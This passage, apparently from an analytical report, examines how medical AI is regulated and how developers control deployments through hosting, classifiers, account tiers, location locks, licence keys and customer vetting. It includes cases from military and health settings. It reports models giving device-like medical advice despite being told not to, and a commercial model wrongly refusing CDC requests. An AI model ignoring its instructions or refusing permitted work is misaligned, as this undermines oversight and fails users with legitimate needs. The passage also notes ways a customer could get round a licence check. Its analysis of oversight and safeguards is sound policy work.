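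If the manufacturer advertises the same program for teenagers, the advertisement is evidence of a new intended use, and selling the program for that use without authorisation can be illegal. It makes sense to treat doctors differently from manufacturers because a doctor knows the patient, decides one case at a time and answers for the result. The manufacturer earns money from every sale, and it would have little reason to pay for studies of other uses if one authorisation allowed it to promote them all.

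A drawback of this arrangement is that the company with the most data on an unapproved use has to be careful about sharing it. American courts are also wary of punishing truthful speech. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned drug salesman Alfred Caronia's conviction for promoting unapproved uses. FDA guidance from January 2025 describes conditions under which companies can give health professionals scientific information about unapproved uses.

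Off-label use is particularly easy with conversational software because a patient can type a question about something else. In November 2025, FDA advisers considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for treating depression in adults. Mondaq reported that experts at the meeting warned of "scope creep", meaning use beyond the device's intended purpose and the settings in which the company had validated it.

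A general-purpose chatbot has no authorised medical use, so a doctor who asks one for a diagnosis is not, strictly speaking, using a device off-label. The cardiologist in the example can start from evidence in adults and judge how far it applies to a teenager, but no regulator has reviewed evidence on any medical use of the chatbot.

### Chatbots that say they are not for diagnosis

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can connect their medical records and wellness apps to it, and OpenAI says it is meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat. That month, Anthropic let users connect health records to its model Claude, which can explain test results and help prepare questions for appointments. Anthropic said Claude directs people to professionals for personal guidance. OpenAI also launched a version for hospitals that gives clinicians answers with citations. Citations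 help with the fourth criterion, but a doctor still needs time to read them.

The American exemptions offer little protection to a company whose consumer chatbot tells people which illness probably explains their symptoms. The decision support exemption covers only software for health professionals, and the wellness exemption does not cover diagnosis. The company therefore relies largely on its claim that the product provides information and is not intended to diagnose. MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots as currently outside the FDA's purview.

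Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, reject that position for ChatGPT Health. They argue that its intended use already includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral, and that it lacks real safeguards against large-scale use in other ways. They conclude that it is an unregulated medical device and that the FDA should intervene. Their case is stronger for a dedicated health product than for an ordinary chatbot, because designing a product to invite people to upload their medical records is evidence of how its maker intends it to be used.

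Instructing a model to avoid device-like advice may not keep it outside the device rules. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, simulated a clinician using two popular language models, neither of which the FDA had authorised for decision support. The models readily gave device-like advice across a range of scenarios, even when told not to. This happened most often in simulated emergencies, according to *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, published by Penn LDI, where Weissman is a senior fellow. The FDA is least willing to exempt software used in emergencies. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may follow such instructions better. But refusing to help in an emergency can also cause harm, especially if nobody qualified is nearby.

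### Disappearing disclaimers

Companies can also have the model warn users. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models gave such warnings. In early 2025 they put 500 common health questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They did the same with 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, asking questions such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if the model explicitly said it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

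The share of answers to the health questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the only 2022 model tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. The image models that diagnosed more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers.

Sharma and colleagues report that the share of images for which models gave disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and more than a quarter of the other images, while the other three models from 2025 gave almost none. A simple average reproduces the paper's figure for health questions. For images, the same method gives about 10% across the four models, so the decline is real but smaller than reported.

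The definition of a disclaimer also matters, because advice to see a doctor did not count as one. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, published in March 2026, counted both disclaimers and referrals and found at least one of them in 99% of responses. Models may therefore have stopped saying they are unqualified but kept sending people to doctors, which is arguably the more useful of the two.

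Disclaimers are still less reliable in answers about images. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, an August 2026 study of questions about low back pain, 82.8% of answers to text questions had a disclaimer, compared with 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 gave none with images, though the study included only 50 image answers. Results also vary between tests. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found none in a late 2024 version of the same model's answers about mammograms.

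A disclaimer may have little effect on a product's legal status. In its August 2026 paper, the FDA suggests that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an answer less directive if the rest of it tells the patient what to do.

### Can a stated use limit a model that answers anything?

The August paper sketches an approach in which the FDA would rate how far a function goes from giving information towards acting on its own, and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. In the paper's examples, which Innolitics reports, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, even though both are only information. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is also considering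 how to treat conversations that begin with general information and become more directive.

However, the paper does not explain which functions count as devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. This is the question that matters most to chatbot companies. The paper also does not change any policy. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes it as a request for early input, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

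Those who doubt that intended use can limit a language model have a practical argument as well as a legal one. A manufacturer normally starts from a defined purpose, lists what could go wrong and tests its controls. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general capabilities of language models conflict with this approach under the EU regulation, even after a company has adapted the model to one medical task. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) finds a related gap in the FDA's paper, which discusses how to test a generative product but doesn't explain how a manufacturer should write the requirements for those tests.

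Luis Gil Abinader, a patient advocate at the nonprofit Generation Patient, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health.

Defenders of claims-based rules worry about losing useful tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part risk rating but argues that the FDA should apply the word "device" only to software that meets the statutory definition. It warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to beneficial tools. If every chatbot that can discuss an illness were a device, its maker would have to seek authorisation for an almost unlimited range of questions or have the chatbot refuse to answer them. If it refused, a parent asking at night whether a fever is dangerous would get less help than from a search engine.

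Part of this disagreement can be tested. One benchmark in the FDA's paper would measure whether a product stays within its scope during long conversations and when users try to push it out, and would count unnecessary refusals as failures. If a narrow product passes, its intended use describes what it actually does, and a claim-based rule works reasonably well. The test means little for a general chatbot, which has no scope to stay within.

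For dedicated health products, the FDA could consider the design and typical conversations as well as the company's description. The regulation on intended use already allows this, so the agency would not need to treat every chatbot as a device. Until the FDA decides, the uncertainty mostly deters companies that expect to be regulated. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many are staying with administrative tools because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Consumer chatbots answer many of the same medical questions without any FDA review.

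## Choosing a form of delivery and building in technical limits

A written limit works only if customers read and follow it. A developer can also keep some power to enforce its limits, and how much depends mainly on where the model runs.

| Form of delivery | Who can see requests | Who can change the model's behaviour | Who can suspend one customer | Who can withdraw the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
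| Hosted by the developer | The developer, as far as its privacy terms allow | The developer, at any time | The developer, by closing the account | The developer, for everyone at once |
| Hosted by a cloud partner | The partner, and the developer if their agreement gives it access | The developer makes new versions and the partner installs them | The partner, perhaps at the developer's request | The partner, perhaps at the developer's request |
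| Delivered copy | The customer | The customer, by installing a new version or changing the settings | Nobody else, unless the copy needs a licence key that the developer can refuse to renew | The customer, by deleting it |
| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy, including by retraining it | Nobody | Nobody, once people have downloaded it |

Even hosted delivery gives the developer less control than the table suggests if customers use the model through an integrator. Suppose the speech-to-text developer learns that one hospital is using its model on emergency calls. It can close the integrator's account, but that also cuts off every other hospital the integrator serves. To avoid this, it could require the integrator to label each hospital's requests with a code unique to that hospital. The developer could then block one code without learning the hospital's name.

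Seeing the requests also doesn't reveal the whole deployment context, such as whether anyone reads the notes.

A developer can start with hosted delivery and hand out copies later, but it cannot take back weights it has published. That is a good reason to host a new model at first, while the developer is still learning how it fails.

### Two classified military deployments

In March 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the department, states that once Anthropic provides a model to the department or a main contractor, Anthropic cannot see the prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. The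 government did not dispute this.

The installed model also does not change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and with a baseline. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The court therefore called Anthropic's usage policy "a purely contractual limit". The model might still refuse some requests because of whatever safety training it retains, but Anthropic would not find out which requests it refused or answered.

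OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the model runs only in the cloud and OpenAI operates the protective software around it. This software includes safety classifiers, which are separate models that score requests or answers and can flag or block them. OpenAI can update the classifiers during the deployment. OpenAI does not provide copies of the model for edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. OpenAI engineers with security clearances assist the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

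OpenAI argues that this makes its limits more enforceable than a usage policy would. That is right as a matter of architecture, because a company whose software examines the requests has a chance of noticing a breach, while Anthropic has none. OpenAI also states that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment, which is doubtful. A weapon with a reliable connection could send its sensor data to a model in the cloud and act on the reply. Keeping the model off the weapon rules out uses in which the connection is slow or jammed, and the classifiers and the contract have to address the other uses.

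Classifiers have trouble with some of these uses because they rely mostly on text. A request to match two lists of names can look the same whether the lists contain foreign soldiers or American protesters. According to a memo published by The Information and cited in the court order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor, hours after the department had broken with Anthropic. But OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for what the classifiers catch or miss, so it doesn't refute the criticism.

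### Classifiers, account tiers and wrongly refused requests

In a typical hosted product, a classifier scores each request. If the score is above a threshold, the software blocks the request or sends it for a closer check. Another classifier may score the answer, because a harmless-looking request can produce a harmful reply. The speech developer has never tested its product on emergency calls, so it could train a classifier to recognise them and have the product refuse to summarise them.

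When forbidden requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more legitimate requests than forbidden ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 1,000 of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would stop 950 forbidden requests, miss 50, and flag about 10,000 legitimate ones.

The developer can reduce wrong refusals by having a slower, more accurate model recheck every request the classifier flagged. If this model clears 95% of the legitimate requests and 5% of the forbidden ones, about 500 legitimate requests and about 900 forbidden ones remain blocked. The second check prevents about 9,500 wrong refusals a day but lets through nearly 50 more forbidden requests.

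The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that a request is forbidden, *H* the harm of answering a forbidden request, and *B* the harm of blocking a legitimate one. Blocking does less harm on average when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If answering a forbidden request is 999 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one, the developer should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being forbidden.

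The chance that someone requesting dangerous information intends harm depends on who is asking as well as on the wording. Suppose that one in 100 members of the public who ask how to grow a certain dangerous bacterium wants to hurt people, but only one in 100,000 people who ask from a public health laboratory does. A rule that blocks requests when the chance of harmful intent is above a threshold between those two rates would block the public and let the laboratory through. A classifier that receives only the text has to treat identical requests from the two groups alike.

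In 2025, Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The CDC was using that model instead of Claude Gov, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court's order does not describe the requests or explain whether a classifier or the model's own training caused the refusals. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. The court found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

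Fixing the mistake took several organisations. During an outbreak, an agency may not have time to wait for its vendor and the vendor's partners to work out an exemption.

Account tiers let the developer prepare exemptions in advance by checking an organisation once and then loosening some limits for its account. For example, the terms for the military's use of Claude had fewer restrictions than the commercial terms and permitted offensive cyber operations.

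But a tier applies to everyone who uses the account, including an employee with bad intentions or a thief with a stolen password. The developer should therefore loosen only the limits that get in the way of the organisation's work. A hospital needs frank answers about overdoses, but not help breaking into computers.

### Location locks and DJI's decision to remove one

A location lock compares the product's position with a map and disables functions in places where the developer doesn't want people to use them. A road-type lock, like the one the Tesla plaintiffs wanted, does the same for certain types of road.

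A product's location often gives only a rough idea of its use. A satellite receiver can place a car on the motorway when the car is on the service road beside it. A hosted speech product can estimate the user's location from a network address, but a hospital ward and the café downstairs may share an address.

DJI, a large drone maker, introduced a location lock in 2013. Fortune (2015) described an updated version, in which the drone used GPS to compare its position with a map of no-fly zones. The app warned the pilot near a restricted zone, and the drone would not enter it. Owners with verified accounts could temporarily unlock some zones, because some pilots have good reasons to fly there.

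On 13 January 2025 DJI removed the lock from most of its drones in the United States. The lock had kept pilots away from places such as airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. The app now shows a warning in those places but doesn't stop the flight.

DJI (2025) gave several reasons for the change. Formal drone rules were sparse in 2013, but aviation authorities have since drawn official maps and now enforce their own regulations. DJI replaced its own zones with those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Drones also now broadcast an identification signal, known as Remote ID, which helps the authorities find pilots who break the rules. DJI also cited the regulatory principle that the operator bears final responsibility, and described the change as putting control back in the operator's hands. It had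 already made similar changes in several European countries in 2024.

The official maps were a good reason to replace DJI's zones, but not a reason to let drones fly into the official ones. The identification signal helps the police find a pilot, but perhaps after the drone has come close to a plane. So the case for removing the lock rests mostly on the claim that the operator should decide whether to fly. That claim is strong for a fire service that has to fly over a wildfire immediately, but weak for a hobbyist who dismisses warnings out of habit. DJI could have kept the lock for hobbyists and given verified emergency services a standing exemption.

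The lock was voluntary, so DJI was free to remove it. A manufacturer can remove a voluntary lock with a single software update, even if a regulator relies on it.

The drone's operator had to connect the app to the internet and accept the update, so drones that stayed offline presumably kept the old lock. A developer that wants to add a lock to products it has already sold faces the same obstacle, and customers have less reason to accept an update that restricts what their product can do.

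### Licence keys and expiry dates

A licence key can give the developer some control over a delivered copy. The key is a small file containing the customer's name, the permitted computers and an end date, with a digital signature that only the developer can produce. Whenever the product starts, it checks the key and won't run if the signature is invalid or the end date has passed. The developer can suspend the customer by not sending the next key. This works without an internet connection, since someone can bring the new key on a memory stick.

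However, the customer controls the computer, so a skilled one can turn back its clock, delete the check, or copy the model's parameters into other software. Encrypting the parameters so that only a protected chip can unlock them makes this harder. Encryption doesn't help with open weights, because people already have the parameters in readable form.

Expiry dates can also take old versions out of use. An expiry date would have forced the organisations that kept using the first version of Epic's sepsis model to replace it or go without. But adjusting the second version to a hospital's own patients takes time, so a sudden cut-off could have left some wards with no alarm or a badly adjusted one. An expiry date in a hospital product therefore needs months of warnings and a grace period long enough to test the replacement.

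### Training the model to judge its context

A developer can also train the model to adapt to the setting it appears to be in. For example, the speech model could learn to mark uncertain drug names whenever the integrator's instructions mention a hospital. The learned behavior is stored in the model's parameters, so it comes with a delivered copy, whereas a separate classifier may not. But people who have the parameters can retrain the model to behave differently.

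OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026. One aim is for models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, integrators (which OpenAI calls "developers") direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

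A new part of OpenAI's Model Spec covers how models should use earlier conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should adapt to what it knows about the user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. It should also not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task.

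Under such a scheme, an integrator can tell the model that all its users are hospital pharmacists, so the model may discuss doses in more detail than it would with a stranger. But the integrator cannot remove the limits that OpenAI has set.

OpenAI does not want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. It explained in March 2026 that this would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

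Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's counterpart, the Claude Constitution, as emphasising character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Rules make the model's behaviour easier for an integrator to predict and test. But a model with good character might respond better in a situation that nobody wrote a rule for, such as when a speech product picks up the sound of a patient collapsing.

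Both approaches depend on what people tell the model, which it usually can't check. Anyone can claim to be a nurse, and a real nurse may not think to mention it. A model that readily accepts such claims is easy to misuse, but one that often rejects them fails people who are telling the truth. An integrator's description deserves more trust than a stranger's, because the integrator has an account to lose and may require its users to log in. But the integrator may not know when a clinic lends its password to a pharmacy.

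Training also doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. The German site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, presented tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec, and called it a "north star" towards which the company keeps working. Training works well for adjusting how cautiously a model answers, but it isn't reliable enough to enforce an absolute prohibition, so the developer should add a check outside the model.

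### What these controls cost the customer

Hosted delivery can send a patient's words to a company the patient has never heard of. The developer can limit this exposure by deleting each recording once it has returned the text and run the classifier, but then it has little to investigate if someone later reports a problem. Another option, suggested by Claude Gov's monitor, is for hospitals to keep the risk scores and send the developer only monthly totals. The developer would have to trust the hospitals' figures, but it would at least learn that a problem existed.

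Hosting also makes customers dependent on the developer, which can change the model without notice. A delivered copy remains the version the customer tested, which suits the maker of a medical device, but its faults remain until someone replaces the copy. The developer can offer hosted customers some of this stability by keeping old versions available for a fixed period.

The most serious worry is losing the service in an emergency. In a memo of 2 March 2026, the under secretary of war Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no way to do this, and the government stopped relying on the claim. By its own description, OpenAI has more power of this kind over its deployment, since an updated classifier could block requests that worked the day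 before. On this point, an army that fears interference has reason to prefer Anthropic's architecture, but the power to block requests is a reason for people who fear misuse by the army to prefer OpenAI's.

Outside the military, there is more room for compromise. Many hospital record systems have an emergency override that lets a doctor open a restricted record by giving a reason, which someone reviews later. A developer could offer verified hospitals a similar override for some classifiers. It should not offer one for requests such as help making a biological weapon, because a review afterward would come too late.

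The customer also needs to plan for outages. Doctors can type their notes if dictation software stops, but if a stroke alarm stops, the hospital needs either staff who know it has stopped and can watch the patients themselves, or a simpler local copy of the alarm that takes over.

A customer can lose a hosted service even if the vendor wants to keep supplying it, and finding alternatives is easier before that happens. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and some of them blocked Claude the same day. Three days later, the health department was telling its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

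## Vetting customers and deciding whether to accept a large order

A developer has the most freedom to choose before it accepts an order. Once a hospital has trained its staff and connected its systems, withdrawing the product can itself put patients at risk. Customer vetting, the check before the sale, can follow five steps:

1. Identify the buyer, and find out who will use the product if the buyer plans to resell it.
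2. Ask for the deployment context, such as which wards will use the product, who will read its output and what staff will do if it stops working.
3. Compare the answers with the assumptions of use.
4. Grade the risk by how badly an error could hurt someone and how likely staff are to catch the error first.
5. Send high-risk orders to someone whose pay does not depend on the sale and who has the authority to refuse.

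Suppose one buyer wants a speech-to-text product for letters that a secretary checks, and another wants it for drug doses that doctors dictate at night. The developer hasn't tested the product for the second use, because it has never measured errors in drug names. It could run that test before deciding, or sell the product for letters only. It would need to refuse the order only if the buyer insisted on using the product for doses without the test.

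The fifth step matters because buyers' answers are often vague. If a buyer writes that "clinical staff will supervise the system", a salesperson who earns a commission may honestly take this to mean that a doctor reads every note. A reviewer with nothing to gain from the sale is more likely to ring the hospital and ask.

### How two companies check customers and uses

Anthropic blocks some hacking-related requests to its models, which hinders professional security testers. They can apply for looser limits through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026.

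| Tier | Typical applicant | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | A company's security team, or an individual researcher | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | A firm that tests systems by attacking them with permission | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | A team that attacks critical systems, such as power grids, to test them | Up to 25 | None, because Anthropic reviews each case in depth with the US government |

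An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, and describe its security work. For the second tier, it must also provide evidence of competence. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, to a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. But applicants attest to their own security controls, which for the upper tiers include background checks on staff.

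The programme's approval covers only an organisation's own systems, and the organisation must apply again for each product or service it offers to customers. It must explain what the product does, who uses it and how they interact with it, and a named company officer must sign off. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can write their own prompts. A developer of medical AI could also require separate approval for each product, so that approving an integrator's note-taking product would not cover its later products.

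These checks mainly aim to keep out people with bad intentions. A hospital would pass the identity checks easily and could still use a dictation product on a ward where it doesn't work. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses reviews come closer to what a medical developer needs, because they examine how the product will be used. Criteria that trigger a review include a possible effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities and a risk of significant physical or psychological injury. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), health and life sciences produced more cases in 2024 than any other field. The reviewers, who include engineers, lawyers and social scientists, can set requirements that a product team has to meet.

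Microsoft carried out more than 450 of these reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). About 30% came from staff who build custom systems for customers. The number of reviews does not show how often they stop a sale. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported Microsoft's earlier claim that it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. To judge whether the reviews work, an outsider would need to know how many orders Microsoft refused or changed, and how many approved systems later caused harm. The published rules for Anthropic's programme likewise describe how to apply but not how many applicants fail.

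### Why a large order is hard to refuse

Vetting is easiest when the order is small. If one customer would provide 40% of a developer's profit, the developer is under pressure to accept the order and may hire staff and sign leases because of it. The pressure grows after the sale, because suspending that customer over a fault would then mean laying off staff.

Sales targets can give individuals different incentives from the company's. A salesperson with a 2% commission on a $20 million margin earns $400,000, usually long before anyone knows whether the product hurts patients. The company can pay the commission in parts, each after a review of how the product has performed. Keeping the reviewer independent is harder in a small company, where a very large order affects everyone's job and pay. Such a company could hire an outside reviewer, or write down the conditions for refusing an order before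 negotiations start.

Managers may also argue that a rival will fill the order if they don't. If the order would cause 100 injuries a year, and a rival with an equally dangerous product would fill it with probability *q*, refusing prevents 100(1 − *q*) injuries a year on average. At *q* = 0.8, that is still 20 injuries. A likely rival sale does reduce the benefit of refusing, but the people who estimate *q* often want the sale, so their estimate may be too high. A rival's product may also be safer, in which case losing the order is good for patients.

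Money already spent on the order can also distort the decision. If the developer has spent $3 million connecting its product to the buyer's record system, that money is gone whether or not the sale goes ahead, so it is no reason to accept. But the manager who approved the spending has a personal reason not to see it wasted. Vetting the buyer before the integration work starts avoids this pressure.

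A large buyer may have enough bargaining power to change the terms, as the US military tried to do with Anthropic. A hospital group might agree to every clinical condition but refuse to report errors or to let the developer pause deliveries. The price and the safety conditions are then negotiated together, and a salesperson can give up error reporting to protect the price. The reviewer therefore needs to approve the final terms as well as the original order.

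### A worked example

Suppose a hospital group orders 10,000 bedside units that turn a doctor's speech into drug orders, and the seller's margin on the sale is $20 million. Staff use each unit 1,000 times a year, and one use in 100,000 causes a serious injury that costs $500,000 in care, lost income and other harm. The units would cause 100 injuries a year, costing $50 million in total.

The seller's result over a period of *t* years is

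*M* − *s* × *n* × *u* × *r* × *c* × *t*,

where *M* is the margin, *s* the share of the injury costs that the seller bears, *n* the number of units, *u* the uses per unit each year, *r* the injury rate per use, and *c* the cost of an injury. A seller that bears 20% of the costs gains $10 million in the first year. One that bears all of them loses $30 million. The seller breaks even at 40%.

| Share of injury costs borne by the seller | Result after one year | Result after three years |
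|---|---|---|
| 20% | Gain of $10 million | Loss of $10 million |
| 40% | Zero | Loss of $40 million |
| 100% | Loss of $30 million | Loss of $130 million |

Under the assumptions of the three-year column, the seller earns its margin once, at the sale, but injuries continue for as long as the hospitals use the units. A seller that looks only at the current financial year can therefore accept an order that loses it money over three years, even when others bear 80% of the harm. Those others are mostly patients, hospitals and insurers, and in the first row they bear $40 million of harm in the first year.

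The example leaves out the injuries that the units prevent. Suppose the units cause 100 injuries a year but replace doctors' handwritten orders that caused 150. The hospitals would then have 50 fewer injuries a year. But a seller that paid for all 100 injuries and received nothing for the 150 prevented would still lose money and would probably refuse the order. The seller's profit is therefore a poor guide to whether the sale is good for patients, and the reviewer should compare the product with what the hospitals do now.

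### Delivering the order in stages

The seller rarely knows the injury rate in advance. It can learn more by shipping 200 units first and deciding on the other 9,800 later. Over a year, the hospitals would use the first batch 200,000 times, which at the assumed rate would cause two injuries on average. If injuries occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. Even a seller that bears the whole cost would expect to pay about $1 million for these injuries, against a margin of $400,000 on the batch, but it would probably learn of the problem before shipping the full order.

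But a buyer in a hurry may allow only three months. The expected number of injuries then falls to 0.5, and the chance of seeing at least one falls to 39%.

A year without injuries is also limited evidence of safety. If no injuries occur in *N* uses, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*, at 95% confidence. For 200,000 uses, that is about one injury in 67,000, which is higher than the rate in the example. A seller that bears all the costs breaks even in the first year at one injury in 250,000 uses. Showing that the rate is lower than that would take about 750,000 uses without an injury, or 750 units running for a year.

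Counting the dangerous errors that staff catch in time gives an answer sooner than counting injuries. If nurses caught 50 such errors for every one that injured a patient, the first batch would produce about 100 caught errors a year, or about eight a month. The developer would need the hospital to record these errors, and should choose ordinary wards for the first batch, because a hospital that wants the full order quickly has a reason to offer its best-staffed ward.

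Microsoft released Smart Impression in stages. The product drafts the summary at the end of a radiologist's report, and the radiologist has to approve the draft before it enters the patient's record. The first release went to over 100 radiologists in community hospitals, private practices and university hospitals, who used it on 40,000 reports. Microsoft interviewed them, visited three sites and changed the model before a wider preview. By the end of that preview, radiologists were accepting half the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. These figures show that the drafts were useful, but they are weaker evidence of safety, since a tired radiologist can accept a draft that leaves out a tumour.

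### Why suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

In the early 1990s, several large American chemical companies refused orders from makers of heart valves, pacemakers and other implants because the orders were too small. The implant makers had been buying ordinary plastics and silicones from companies like DuPont, which sold mainly to industries such as cars and textiles. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes how this supply broke down.

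Since the 1950s, DuPont had sold materials to device makers while stating that they were not made for medical use. Device makers had to rely on their own medical judgement. One of them, Vitek, used a DuPont material in jaw implants that began to break up in patients. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, and patients filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had money. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and by two different estimates the company's costs were thousands of times its sales. Galasso and Luo put its total revenue from the implants at a few thousand dollars and its costs at more than $40 million over ten years. A U.S. House committee report puts sales at less than $100 and legal costs at several million dollars.

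DuPont eventually won every case that went to trial, according to Galasso and Luo, though it lost at least once along the way. The Gray Sheet's *DuPont* reported that an Oregon court had awarded a patient $468,000 because DuPont failed to warn consumers, and that the company planned to appeal. People still sued despite the disclaimer, though it may have helped DuPont win.

DuPont then stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. It would supply makers of temporary implants only if they bought directly from DuPont under a contract that "expressly acknowledges the contemplated use", according to Medtech Insight. Other suppliers followed. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared product liability lawsuits. Many of those that stayed required buyers to cover the supplier's legal costs and to prove in advance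 that they had the insurance and assets to do so.

This is unusually direct evidence of how money affects the decision to supply. Galasso and Luo explain the decision with a simple model. Suppose no implant maker would pay more than 1 for a unit of material, and demand at price *p* is 1 − *p*. If each unit sold brings an expected legal cost *l*, the supplier's profit is (*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = (1 + *l*)/2. As *l* rises, the price rises and fewer makers buy. Once *l* reaches 1, no price both covers the legal cost and attracts buyers, so the supplier leaves the market. It loses little if it sells most of its material elsewhere.

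The retreat affected far more products than the ones that had failed. Galasso and Luo found that after 1990, patenting of implants fell by 36% relative to other medical devices, even excluding jaw and breast implants, the two types at the centre of the lawsuits. Patenting by American implant makers also fell relative to that of foreign ones, which had better access to foreign materials, so a general loss of demand for implants is less likely to explain the fall. Galasso and Luo estimate the potential cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the benefit of avoiding any injuries those devices would have caused.

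Congress responded with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, which protects suppliers. Under the Act, a supplier is generally liable for harm from an implant only if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material did not meet the agreed specifications. Courts can dismiss other claims early, before legal costs mount, though they can bring a negligent supplier back into the case later. A year later, Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers* reported only a modest improvement in supply. Implant patenting took four or five years to recover.

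Galasso and Luo suggest that similar withdrawals could happen in AI and robotics, because large suppliers there also serve many small companies that might go bankrupt after an accident. For example, if hospitals bring in 0.5% of the speech developer's revenue and one lawsuit could cost more than that, the developer may ban all medical use, including uses where its model works well. The developer may impose such a ban, which can look cautious, without comparing the risk to patients with the benefit.

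Protecting suppliers also gives them less reason to vet their buyers, because they bear little of the harm. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a separate study of medical devices, Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits appear to push manufacturers towards safer designs. A developer that can test its model on drug names and correct it has a weaker claim to protection than the chemical suppliers, whose case was strong because they had no part in designing the implants.

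### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the general public. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could write programs to exploit them. Anthropic gave access to 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic wanted them to repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Amazon's cloud service, which resold the model, also offered it only to organisations on an approved list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

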